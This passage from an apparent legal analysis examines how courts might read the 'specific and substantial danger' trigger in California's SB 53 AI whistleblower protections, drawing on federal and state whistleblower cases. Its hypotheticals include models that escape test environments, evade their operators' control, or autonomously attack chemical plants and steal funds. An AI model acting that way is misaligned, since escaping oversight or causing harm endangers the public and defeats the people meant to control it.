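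The court then set out factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific. It treated the likelihood and timing of the harm as bearing on whether the danger is specific. A disclosure should not qualify if the harm could occur only "under speculative or improbable conditions", and harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future. The severity of the consequences bears on whether the danger is substantial.

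Likelihood and timing are strange measures of specificity. In ordinary English, a danger is specific if it is well defined, even if it is unlikely or distant. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a named city in 2060. That danger is very specific, but it would do badly on both factors.

When the case returned two years later, the Federal Circuit applied the factors itself in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Chambers had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court ruled that this statement qualified because traffic accidents are a serious danger to the public and Chambers had named the road, the cause and the consequence. The harm was also certain because it had already happened.

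Chambers had also told the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. The court held that this statement was not protected because a budget figure is not a disclosure of danger, even though the lack of money explained the shortage of officers. The case went back to the Board, which in January 2011 ordered the department to reinstate her.

The separate treatment of the budget figure matters for AI employees. If a safety researcher's letter to the Attorney General describes a dangerous test result and also reveals the developer's spending on its next training run, the developer could argue, by analogy with Chambers, that the test result is protected and the spending figure is not. The researcher would answer that the spending shows how soon the danger will grow, but that argument works only if the letter makes the connection.

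Reviewing earlier cases, the Federal Circuit found that the employees who succeeded had shown either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". For example, an Air Force employee reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar hazards. An employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. The ruling in her case was only that her allegations were detailed enough for the Board to hear it.

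The most useful comparison for AI is a 1992 case in which the Board protected a complaint by a designer of body armor for soldiers. He reported that real anti-personnel mines were much more powerful than the threat the Army had asked him to design for, so soldiers relying on the armor could be killed or maimed. He did not have to wait for a soldier to die before reporting the danger. An AI employee could make a similar report by showing that a developer tested its safeguards only against amateurs, while its own security team expects attacks by skilled criminals or foreign governments.

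Several of these cases also suggest that "public" includes insiders. The danger was to the agency's own workers in the sandblasting case and to soldiers in the body armor case. So a danger to more than 50 of a developer's own staff would probably be a danger to the public under SB 53.

### Dangers that were too vague or too remote

Richard Herman was chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida. The camp had no suicide watch room but had an informal arrangement to use one at a nearby military hospital. In 1997 Herman urged the associate warden to put the arrangement in writing or create a room at the camp. He was later reassigned to another prison and claimed retaliation. According to Syfert's *Richard D. Herman v. Dep't of Just*, an online copy of the 1999 opinion, the Federal Circuit found no substantial and specific danger. Herman had complained only that the arrangement was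 informal, not about the room or the terms. He feared that somebody might have "dropped the ball" one day. The camp had not put an inmate on suicide watch for at least three years.

The last fact would give a developer only weak support for arguing that a danger is speculative because nothing like it has happened recently. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the size SB 53 requires, so that argument would defeat almost any warning. Three years without an emergency is some evidence of how often a small prison camp needs a suicide watch room, but it is little evidence about rare catastrophes, particularly when the technology changes every few months. Herman's deeper problem was that he had identified no defect. If he had reported that the hospital was turning the camp's inmates away, he would have had a much better case, even without a recent emergency.

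The Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017) is the decision that comes closest to addressing the risk of an unlikely catastrophe. Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, worked on a satellite payload that detects nuclear explosions in space. He objected when his supervisor considered cutting the payload's funding, and later claimed that he was denied a promotion because of his objections. He argued that losing the ability to detect nuclear detonations would endanger the public.

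The Board accepted that a loss of detection could affect public safety. But Standley had not alleged any quantifiable harm or likelihood of harm, and so had shown only "a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The court found no error in the Board's reasoning.

The Standley decision is a weak precedent against an employee who fears that a model will one day help someone build a weapon. The opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels of the same court. Standley represented himself and did not challenge the Board's findings about likelihood. A group of agencies decided whether to fund the payload, several of their officials opposed it, and the law left them free to detect explosions by other means. Standley also never gave a likelihood, which an AI employee could do by reporting, for example, that a model succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts to escape a test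 environment.

The Federal Circuit's *Etzel v. EPA* (2024), also nonprecedential, closely resembles the Senate committee's example of an unprotected critic. Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician and epidemiologist, ran the agency's children's health office and helped write a national plan against lead poisoning. In October 2018 she told CBS that the government had no intention of seriously changing children's exposure to lead, and that children would "continue to be poisoned". Nobody disputed that lead harms children, but the court ruled against her because she had not named any measure the plan should have included or any other specific flaw in it.

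Etzel argued that the harm was already happening, which should have satisfied the timing factor. The Federal Circuit answered that lead poisoning existed regardless, and that she had not shown how the EPA's inaction would make it worse. Chambers, by comparison, had linked an increase in accidents to fewer patrols. The court also held that neither the gravity of lead poisoning nor Etzel's expertise could make a general warning specific.

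The result seems harsh, since Etzel knew more about the plan than almost anyone, but the same reasoning could easily apply to AI. An employee who tells the Attorney General that a company "isn't taking biological risk seriously and people will die" is making a claim much like Etzel's. The same employee could instead report that the company will remove a filter for questions about pathogens from next month's release, and that without it the model guides novices through steps they could not complete before. That report includes a decision, a date and the harm that the decision adds.

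These cases create a problem for employees who report very large but very unlikely harms. The securities-law reading of "material" lets the number of deaths make up for a low probability, but the federal danger cases count gravity only toward whether the danger is substantial. An employee could therefore prove a catastrophic risk and still lose because the danger is not "specific".

The employee has some good counterarguments. The court has described likelihood and timing as factors and has never set a minimum probability. In 2008 the Federal Circuit wrote that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify, which taken literally would exclude almost every warning. But in 2010 it asked whether harm was likely in the "reasonably foreseeable future", and in Standley's case the judges treated the earlier statement as applying to dangers that are not substantial and specific.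 The best counterargument is the Senate committee's example of the engineer. A badly cooled reactor presents a small chance of an enormous accident at an unknown date, and the committee considered that specific enough.

### What the Supreme Court left open in MacLean

The best-known federal whistleblower case about public safety gives almost no guidance on what counts as a substantial and specific danger. Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal based in Las Vegas. Proskauer's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015) recounts that the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential warning in July 2003 about a possible al Qaeda hijacking plot. A few days later, MacLean received a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous and illegal, so he told a reporter, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) later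 fired him.

The federal statute does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and a TSA regulation prohibited MacLean's. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a regulation does not count as "law" in that exception. It also rejected the argument that the statute authorizing the regulation had itself prohibited the disclosure. The government warned that protecting people like MacLean would "gravely endanger public safety", because employees could then decide for themselves which security secrets to reveal. The Court answered that Congress or the President could deal with that concern.

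In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, the Supreme Court affirmed a Federal Circuit decision that had sent the case back to the Board to decide, among other things, whether MacLean reasonably believed that he was disclosing a substantial and specific danger. The Supreme Court did not answer that question or discuss the Chambers factors, so SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, that MacLean "is entitled to protection", goes slightly too far.

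The facts of MacLean's case are a good test of those factors. Officials had warned of a particular kind of attack, and a known set of flights would lose their marshals over a period of a few weeks. But the chance that terrorists would hijack any one of those flights was tiny. Most people would probably say that MacLean disclosed a specific danger. If they are right, a low probability does not rule out a specific danger when the time, place and method are clear. An AI employee can make that argument, but cannot cite the Supreme Court for it.

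The case is also of limited use for disclosures of secrets. SB 53 has no exception like the one in MacLean's case, but section 1107.1 does not protect calls to reporters anyway.

### New York, California's public employers and the federal AI bill

New York Labor Law section 740 is the closest state law, because it covers private employees. It protects a worker who reports an activity, policy or practice that the worker reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, the worker had to report a violation of law that also created such a danger. New York's highest court held in 1990, in *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service*, that fraudulent billing was not enough, because it did not endanger public health or safety. The legislature has since changed the law so that either a violation or a danger is enough. The older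 decisions are therefore more useful for determining which harms affect health or safety than for determining how likely a danger must be when no law is broken.

SB 53 counts $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, but the danger must still be to "public health or safety". A developer could cite the New York billing case to argue that a purely financial loss, however large, does not qualify under SB 53.

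The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's law is broader than SB 53 in covering contractors. But a New York employee must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to the public. SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General.

California already had two standards of its own for government workers. Government Code section 8547.2, which covers state employees, protects good-faith reports of a condition that "may significantly threaten the health or safety of employees or the public", if the employee wants to remedy the condition. That wording is much looser because it omits the word "specific" and covers conditions that only "may" threaten people. Section 53296, which covers employees of local agencies such as cities and counties, uses the federal phrase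 "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and requires the employee to provide the evidence in writing.

PEER (2022), a group that supports whistleblowers in environmental agencies and whose lawyers represented both Chambers and Etzel, scored California's public-sector whistleblower laws. It gave them five out of five for covering dangers to health, safety or the environment, but zero out of five for protecting employees who communicate scientific opinions or report altered technical findings. AI safety staff may face a similar gap. A researcher who says that managers softened a risk assessment is describing a scientific dispute unless the researcher can also explain what danger the softened version conceals or show that the change broke Chapter 25.1.

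A developer can argue that the Legislature must have wanted the stricter test in SB 53, because it could have used the looser wording for state employees but chose words much closer to the federal statute. An employee can reply that this choice shows only that a danger must be specific, and leaves open whether a "specific" danger must also be likely and near in time. The local government statute, section 53296, does not settle the matter, because California courts appear to have said little about its wording.

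Congress may also reuse the phrase for AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report, among other things, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill is not known to have become law as of mid-November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

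Unlike SB 53, the bill has no 50-person threshold, and its danger ground concerns how the company responds to a danger. If a developer discovers that a model can write working attacks on water systems and promptly locks the model down, an employee may have nothing to report under the bill. Under SB 53, protection would depend on whether the developer's activities still pose the danger. The bill would also make federal precedent much more important, because a court would expect Congress to mean the same thing by the same words in two whistleblower laws.

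### Whether California courts would follow the federal cases

California courts treat federal decisions about similar statutes as persuasive but not binding. The leading example for whistleblowers is the California Court of Appeal's 2012 decision in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District*. Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a college dean, sued under section 1102.5 and whistleblower provisions of the Education Code, alleging that her employer had retaliated against her for reporting what she believed were legal violations. The Commission on State Mandates, a state body, describes the Education Code provisions as an adaptation of existing whistleblower laws. The trial judge gave the jury instructions based on federal law, and the jury found against her.

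The appeals court accepted the federal rules that debatable differences of opinion about policy are not protected disclosures and that reporting publicly known facts is not a disclosure. It rejected the federal rules behind jury instructions that let jurors hold an employee's personal motives against her and that denied protection to reports she made to a supervisor in the normal course of her duties. According to Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist* (2012), the court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

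The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 report to the President and Congress, *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, listed several requirements that employees had to meet beyond disclosing wrongdoing, including avoiding normal channels in some situations. In 2012 Congress overturned much of the federal case law behind such requirements, including the rule that an employee loses protection by repeating information that someone had already disclosed. In 2023 the California Supreme Court likewise held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it, and it disapproved of *Mize-Kurzman* to the extent that the earlier case was inconsistent.

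Mize-Kurzman therefore supports looking at federal cases but not adopting them wholesale. The case also concerned reports of legal violations, so the court had no reason to consider the Chambers factors. The rule it accepted about policy disagreements fits the danger trigger badly because, as the Federal Circuit explained in 2008, a decision can be open to reasonable debate and still be dangerous.

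#### The order of the words

Section 1107.1 says "specific and substantial" where the federal statute says "substantial and specific", but the change in order is weak evidence that the Legislature meant to avoid importing the federal cases. Both qualities are required in either order, and there is no apparent reason why reversing them would change what either one means. In Herman's case, the Federal Circuit wrote of a "specific and substantial likelihood" while applying the federal phrase. If the Legislature had wanted to reject more than 40 years of federal decisions, it would have done so more clearly.

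The words that follow the phrase make a greater difference. The federal phrase stands alone, so judges had to use it to exclude dangers that were trivial, improbable or far off. SB 53 requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term already excludes many such dangers. "Substantial" therefore adds little in California, because any danger of more than 50 deaths is grave. If courts also read "specific" to require likely and imminent harm, they would largely override the Legislature's choice to let employees report risks that are only foreseeable and material.

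A developer could answer that each word must add something, and that the Legislature added "specific" because "foreseeable" is such a low bar. That is a fair point, but "specific" still adds something if it requires only that the employee identify what is dangerous and how it could cause harm. An employee who believed, correctly, that advanced AI in general creates a material risk of catastrophe would fail that test, even though it doesn't require an estimate of probability.

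#### Public servants and private AI staff

The main reason to borrow the federal test is that there is no better one. If business groups complain that the phrase is subjective, a judge could answer that federal courts have applied nearly the same words since 1978 and that companies can look up the results. This predictability would also help employees, since an engineer's lawyer could compare a planned report with earlier ones that succeeded.

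The federal caution, however, comes partly from the nature of government. Agencies have to divide limited money among competing risks, and the Federal Circuit observed that almost any decision about police funding could be said to create a danger. If every such complaint counted, employees could use whistleblower law to reopen decisions that belong to elected officials and their appointees. A private company's decision to release a model before a rival does has no such democratic basis, so a court has less reason to defer to it. The developer would say that companies also have to balance risks and budgets, and that judges are no better at running an AI laboratory than a police force. That is a fair reason to exclude complaints about strategy, but not complaints that identify a particular unsafe model.

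A federal employee whose warning does not qualify as a report of danger may still be protected for reporting gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority. SB 53 has no equivalent grounds, so it does not protect a covered employee whose warning fails the test and who has seen no violation of law. A developer would argue that the Legislature chose not to protect reports of bad management, and that courts should not protect them as reports of danger.

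Chambers, Etzel and MacLean all spoke to the press, where a vague warning can frighten the public or reveal secrets before anyone has checked it. A report under SB 53 goes to a listed recipient, who can ask the employee for more detail. A false alarm there does much less harm, which is a reason to be more lenient about how complete the first report must be. Still, the audience may not make a large difference, because Herman and Standley wrote only to their superiors and the courts were no more lenient with them.

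The federal decisions come mostly from a specialized board, with limited review by an appeals court, whereas a retaliation claim under SB 53 can go to a jury. If the judge told jurors that the harm had to be likely and near, they might reject a report about a 1 in 500 chance of a mass-casualty attack without considering the size of the attack. The wording of that instruction could decide the case, as it did in Mize-Kurzman. The federal courts have not settled how far "substantial and specific" is a question for judges. In Etzel's case, the Federal Circuit noted the disagreement over how closely it should review the Board on this point, but did not resolve it because she would have lost either way.

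The most convincing approach would be for a court to borrow the distinction between general criticism and an identified danger, which dates from 1978 and suits private companies as well as agencies. Likelihood and timing would then help the court decide whether the danger is real, without setting a minimum that a rare catastrophe could never reach. But a covered employee cannot count on a court taking this view. It is safer to write a report that would also satisfy the Federal Circuit. Such a report would name the model and the test that revealed the problem, explain what the developer plans to do and when, and describe how that could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage. It should also include any evidence the employee has of how often the problem occurs, even from a small number of tests.

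## When a danger results from a catastrophic risk

A covered employee who relies on SB 53's danger trigger has to meet two tests, while a federal employee who reports a danger has to meet only one. The danger must be "specific and substantial", and it must be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in detail but does not specify how the danger and the risk relate to each other. Three readings are plausible, and they lead to different results when a risk is improbable or mainly financial.

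Under the automatic reading, any catastrophic risk is a specific and substantial danger, so an employee with good reason to believe the risk exists meets the test. Under the filter reading, only catastrophic risks that are concrete, likely and near enough qualify. Under the origin reading, the danger can be smaller than the catastrophe, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk.

### Does every catastrophic risk qualify?

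The reading that a catastrophic risk automatically meets the danger test matches the bill's early drafts. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as protecting employees who reported that a developer's activities "pose a critical risk", which then meant a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered reports that the activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The "specific and substantial danger" wording was in the text by September 5.

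Nobody has publicly explained why. Winshell reported that amendments replaced dozens of lines between September 2 and September 5, mostly to narrow the whistleblower provisions. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details, and his staff did not answer questions about who made the changes.

California courts start with the ordinary meaning of a statute and presume that every word has an effect. They also usually infer that an amendment was meant to change something. The presumption and the inference both count against the automatic reading, under which the Legislature changed nothing by adding the words "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety resulting from" to the July text. The words "resulting from" also fit that reading badly, because a danger normally results from something other than itself.

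An employee could reply that the rule that every word in a statute adds meaning is only a presumption, because legislatures often repeat themselves. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, states the requirement of a material contribution to the harm twice. If the drafters repeated that requirement for emphasis, they may have included "specific and substantial danger" for emphasis too. In ordinary English, any risk of more than 50 deaths is a substantial danger.

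The employee's best evidence is the bill author's statement in the September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The statement describes protection for an employee who discloses "that a developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk", and uses the same words for the anonymous internal channel. It was written or revised after July, because it refers to frontier AI frameworks and the Office of Emergency Services' role, which later amendments added. So Wiener's office was still summarizing the trigger as a report of catastrophic risk after the "specific and substantial danger" wording had appeared, and committee members had that summary before they voted. The developer would answer that a one-line summary leaves things out, and that the same analysis reproduces the danger wording in full a page or two earlier.

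A court would have little reason to rely on other documents from that month that seem to help the employee, because they contain outdated descriptions of the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed a letter from the bill's supporters, which said the bill would let employees report "evidence of catastrophic risks". But the letter also described the Attorney General's power to update who counts as a large developer, which the amendments had removed. The Assembly floor analysis of the September 5 text described the trigger as a "critical risk", a term the bill had dropped by July.

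The committee's September 11 analysis also listed 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower since July. The danger words were not on the list, but that is weak evidence that nobody thought they narrowed the bill, because the list also left out another change that did. That change limited the section to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which excluded most of a developer's staff.

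The hearing itself is ambiguous. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, recites the danger clause and then says "that has been in the bill, I believe, since the beginning". If she meant the clause, she was mistaken, but the mistake suggests that she saw no difference between it and the earlier wording. If she meant whistleblower protections in general, she was right, but the remark doesn't clarify what the clause means. In either case, California courts seldom give much weight to one legislator's statements.

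### The danger words as an extra hurdle

The filter reading gives the words "specific and substantial danger" an effect of their own. The federal cases suggest what that effect would be, because under the Chambers factors a danger is specific only if the harm is likely enough and near enough in time. A developer could also point to the business groups' letter, which told committee members that federal laws already protected employees who reported "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". The letter's example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, was a poor one because that law mainly protects people who report corporate fraud. Still, a court could infer from the letter that members knew they were borrowing an established phrase.

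The same letter is also evidence for the opposite reading, because in it the groups objected to the danger wording as too subjective. If that wording had been a concession that kept improbable risks out of the law, they would probably have welcomed it and asked for more.

A developer would next argue from the statute's wording. The trigger applies when the activities "pose" a danger, in the present tense, whereas Chapter 25.1 requires large developers to assess whether their models have capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The developer would say this difference shows that the Legislature protected only reports of present dangers, not reports of what might become dangerous.

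Because "pose" is in the present tense, it excludes reports about a model that the developer has already deleted or that exists only as a proposal. But a danger can be present while the harm is years away, just as a cracked dam poses a danger on a dry day. The July draft also used "pose", so a court cannot use the verb to determine what the later danger wording added.

Two other passages in SB 53 make it hard to read the trigger as requiring imminent harm. Chapter 25.1 gives a developer 24 hours to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident that poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The danger trigger does not contain "imminent", and courts usually assume that a legislature meant the difference when it uses a word in one part of an act and omits it from another. The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes harm "resulting from the materialization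 of a catastrophic risk". The danger trigger omits "the materialization of", which suggests that the danger can exist before the risk materializes.

Reading "specific" to mean likely and near would also affect the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run. Section 1107.1(e) describes the danger in the same words for that channel, but with a good-faith standard of belief. A developer could then lawfully design a channel that excluded early warnings, unless they involved a violation of Chapter 25.1. Early warnings are the ones a company can act on most easily, so it is hard to see why the Legislature would have wanted this.

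The act's rule of construction also favors the employee. Section 5 of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the Legislature's findings, reproduced by GovBuddy, describe a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". California courts also read laws that protect workers broadly. For example, the state Supreme Court adopted the wider meaning of "disclose" in Kolla's, a 2023 whistleblower case.

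As a developer would point out, liberal construction resolves doubts about a statute's words but does not delete them, so these rules cannot save the automatic reading if the danger words plainly add a requirement. They are still a good reason to choose a mild filter, which gives the danger words some effect, over a strict one. A strict filter requires that the harm be likely and near, while a mild filter requires only that the employee can identify what is dangerous and how it could hurt people. Under the mild filter, the word "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk covers probability.

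### A smaller danger from a larger risk

The Institute for Law & AI treats the danger trigger as a right to report catastrophic risks, and reads it as excluding a risk of 49 deaths. The origin reading complicates this slightly, because the figure of 50 is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and section 1107.1 does not separately require the danger to public health or safety to reach it.

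This matters most when a single incident would harm both people and property. Suppose a covered employee discovers that a model, working unsupervised, could break into a medical supplier and destroy its records and equipment. Replacing them would cost $1.5 billion, and about eight patients would die because their medicine arrived late. The property damage makes the risk catastrophic. Eight deaths is far below 50 but surely a substantial danger to public safety, given that federal judges accepted traffic accidents on a single parkway as one. The danger results from the catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense, since the same attack would cause both harms.

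The origin reading becomes less convincing when the two harms would happen in different incidents. For example, a model that tends to evade its operators' control might have a very small chance of killing thousands of people and a much larger chance of shutting down one town's ambulance service and killing five. An employee might want to report the danger of five deaths because it is easier to prove. The developer would say that this danger does not result from the risk of killing thousands, because both result from the model's tendency to evade control.

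The employee could answer that people often speak of dangers "resulting from" a risk without meaning strict causation. The employee could add that the developer loses nothing it was entitled to, because a catastrophic risk must exist in any case. Anthropic, which supported the bill, used similarly loose language when it told the committee that the protections covered "substantial dangers to public health/safety from catastrophic risk". But the developer's argument is stronger. If a remote risk of catastrophe made every minor hazard with the same cause a protected subject, the thresholds would exclude much less than the Legislature seems to have intended. A court is more likely to accept the origin reading for one incident with mixed harms than for two separate incidents.

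Even the broadest version of the origin reading would not help an employee who believes that a model could kill 49 people and that nothing worse could happen, unless the property damage would also exceed $1 billion. Otherwise, there is no catastrophic risk for the danger to result from.

### A 2 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance

Suppose tests by a security researcher at a frontier developer show that a model can, on its own, take over the control systems of some chemical plants. She estimates a 2 percent chance that a single such attack will kill about 1,000 people in the next year. A colleague reviews the same tests and estimates the chance at 0.1 percent. Both are covered employees, and both report to the Attorney General. The developer fires them.

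An attack of that size passes the death threshold, so the two estimates differ only in probability. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 20 expected deaths a year on the researcher's estimate and one on her colleague's.

On the automatic reading, the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The researcher should meet that test easily. Her colleague probably does too, because a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people is not trivial, and if "material" works as it does in securities law, the size of the harm makes up for some of the improbability.

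A strict filter would probably defeat the colleague's claim and might defeat the researcher's. The researcher's 2 percent chance of an attack this year is far from "likely", and under the federal cases the size of the attack would not make up for that. Her best reply is that the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is about 18 percent if the yearly risk stays the same. For her colleague, it is about 1 percent.

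Under a mild filter, the two employees should usually get the same result, because both can name the model, the plants and the method of attack. The difference between 2 percent and 0.1 percent then matters only to whether the risk is material. An employee who had the same numbers but could not explain the source of the danger would fail the test even at 2 percent.

Under the origin reading, the colleague has another argument. Suppose the same tests suggest a 15 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills five workers at a small plant. That danger is likely enough to pass even a strict filter, but he can rely on it only if the court accepts that a small attack can result from the risk of a large one.

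| Reading | 2 percent a year | 0.1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Protected | Probably protected |
| Strict filter | Doubtful | Almost certainly not protected |
| Mild filter | Protected if the employee can explain the danger | Probably protected on the same condition |
| Origin | Protected | Probably protected, with a second argument from the smaller attack |

SB 53 sets exact figures for deaths, dollars, computing power, revenue, reporting deadlines and penalties, but not for the probability of harm, so none of these results comes from a number in the statute. It also doesn't specify a period for measuring probability, so each side can choose the one that suits it. A risk of 2 percent a year is about 0.17 percent a month and about 18 percent a decade. A developer that plans to withdraw the model in a month will cite the monthly figure. The researcher will cite the figure for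 a longer period if she expects the next model to have the same weakness.

The Legislature's findings give a court some help in choosing between the strict and mild filters. They refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Scale naturally includes how many people could die, so a test based only on likelihood and timing would leave out something the Legislature considered important. The findings do not settle the exact threshold, and a jury could reasonably accept the researcher's claim and reject her colleague's, or accept both.

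### A theft that endangers nobody

The readings differ more sharply when the harm is financial. Suppose a covered employee discovers that a model can, without any human supervision, steal $2 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange whose customers are all investment funds. If the risk is foreseeable and material, it is a catastrophic risk, because the model would commit theft and cause a loss of more than $1 billion in a single incident. But the theft would not injure the funds' managers, and it is hard to say that it endangers anybody's health or safety.

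The employee would argue that the Legislature must have wanted people to report catastrophic financial risks, because the $1 billion threshold would have no effect if only danger to people counted. The April and July drafts would have protected the employee's report, and the committee did not mention a plan to remove financial catastrophes.

The developer has a good answer, because the $1 billion threshold would still matter even if purely financial losses never satisfied the danger trigger. Section 1107's definition of catastrophic risk also helps define critical safety incidents, which determine who is a covered employee. The threshold matters too in mixed cases like the medical supplier. On the employee's reading, by contrast, "to the public health or safety" would add nothing. The presumption against superfluous words therefore favors the developer, and a liberal construction cannot easily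 overcome words this plain.

The Labor Code's treatment of stolen model weights can support either side. Chapter 25.1 counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, but section 1107 adds "damage to, or loss of, property". The developer would argue that this shows the Legislature mentioned property where it meant to include it. The employee would argue that the developer's reading produces an odd result, since a security engineer can be a covered employee because their job is to prevent financial losses, yet have no right under the danger trigger to report even the largest financial loss.

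The employee could also argue that "public safety" includes protection from crime. The Public Safety committees in both houses of the Legislature handle criminal law, including theft, and police exist to deal with threats like a machine that steals on its own. This argument is reasonable, but "danger" next to "health or safety" suggests physical harm, and the New York billing case supports that reading.

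Wiener's comments at the September hearing do not resolve the question. When another member asked about the worst scenarios, he mentioned models that make it easier to shut down the banking system, and cybercrimes that "create huge damages", but he was describing the purpose of the whole bill. When he described the whistleblower provisions, he talked about an employee who sees something "dangerous to public safety".

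Many thefts of this size would also put people at risk. If the model could empty the accounts of a company that pays wages and medical bills, some people would probably go without medicine, and the employee could report that danger as one resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger would not have to affect more than 50 people, because the amount stolen already makes the risk catastrophic. The employee would still need to explain how the theft would lead to injuries, since a long chain of guesses would probably not show a specific danger.

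In the cryptocurrency exchange example, the developer would probably win on the danger trigger. The employee would need to rely on the violation trigger, which could apply if, for example, the developer had publicly denied that its model could steal in this way. The Legislature could cover such cases by adding "or property" after "safety", but Wiener told reporters in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

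## What it takes to have reasonable cause to believe

Under section 1107.1(a), a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a model is dangerous, not proof. SB 53 does not define that phrase, but California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, also uses it, and courts normally assume that a legislature that reuses a phrase intends its established meaning.

The employee must actually hold the belief, and the belief must be objectively reasonable. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who lack the belief or hold it unreasonably, according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). An engineer who thinks a model is harmless but reports it as dangerous to gain leverage in a pay dispute does not meet the first requirement, even if the test results would alarm other people. An engineer who sincerely believes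 that a model is planning to kill many people because its answers have become curt does not meet the second.

The older cases under section 1102.5 are a good guide to how firm a belief must be and how courts assess it. In those cases, though, a court can compare the facts with a statute. The danger test instead requires a belief about what a model might do, and the employee does not need to identify a law.

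### Carter, Ross and Killgore

James Carter taught and coached basketball at a high school where the football coach had advised a student to gain weight by drinking protein shakes containing creatine. About a week after drinking one, the student developed kidney problems and had to go to the hospital. Carter told the athletic director about the advice. He later moved to a school in another district, where the football coach's wife became interim principal, and after two years the district ended his employment. A jury found that his report had been a motivating reason for this and awarded him almost $1.2 million.

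In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), the California Court of Appeal reversed Carter's award for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Such a claim must rest on a statute or the constitution, and the court decided that section 1102.5 did not support his. Creatine was legal, so the football coach had broken no law by recommending it to a student. Carter had gone to the athletic director because he knew the student had been injured, not because he suspected a violation. Even if he had suspected one, nothing in the record would have made the suspicion reasonable.

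Carter's testimony would help much more under a law that protects reports of danger. A covered employee who reports a model because people could get hurt, without thinking about the law, has the belief that the danger trigger requires. The same testimony could defeat a claim under the violation trigger. An employee who worries about both danger and a legal violation should therefore write down both concerns at the time.

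Christopher Ross, a deputy district attorney, did better in the California Court of Appeal's *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019). His office assigned him a murder case whose previous prosecutor thought that the defendant was innocent and that the police had coerced his confession. Ross ordered DNA tests, which pointed away from the defendant, and he repeatedly urged his superiors to dismiss the case. One of them told him not to give the results to the defense, but he already had. An investigator then found recorded phone calls in which the defendant's roommate admitted the murder. The office dismissed the case in February 2014, after transferring Ross out of the homicide unit and placing him on leave.

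Ross had never told his superiors that they were breaking the law, and the trial judge ruled that section 1102.5 did not protect him. The appeals court disagreed. Ross needed "some legal foundation" for his suspicion, and the defendant's right to due process and the rule against pursuing charges without probable cause gave him one. He did not have to mention either to his superiors, because they were prosecutors too and the facts should have raised the same concerns for them.

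By analogy, a safety researcher who tells a manager on the same team that a model produced a working recipe for a nerve agent in 6 of 20 trials does not have to add the words "catastrophic risk". The researcher should explain much more in a report to the Attorney General, because the staff there may not know what the trials measured.

Aaron Killgore worked for SpecPro, a firm the Army Reserve had hired to assess the environmental effects of landing helicopters at a site in Texas. He learned that the Army had already flown training missions there for more than a decade, with little record of fuel spills or erosion. The Army's project leader told the team to leave those flights out of the assessment and to finish it in three months, although such assessments often took nine to eighteen. Killgore told her and his own supervisor that the omission violated federal environmental law. SpecPro fired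 him in June 2017.

In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC*, Killgore believed it was illegal to leave past effects out of an environmental assessment. The trial judge considered this belief unreasonable because an assessment covers the future effects of a proposed action. On appeal in 2022, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that federal regulations also require agencies to include the effects of past actions. One of Killgore's colleagues had called the omission "unethical and probably illegal", and the court took this as a further sign that a jury should decide whether his belief was reasonable.

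The short deadline was not itself a violation, but the judges treated Killgore's complaints about it as part of his larger complaint that the report was incomplete. AI developers often test models under time pressure, so this distinction could come up frequently. An employee who says only that two weeks is too short to test a model is complaining about a schedule. The employee would be describing a possible danger by adding that the deadline forces the team to skip the intrusion tests, and that the last model broke into a simulated water plant during those tests.

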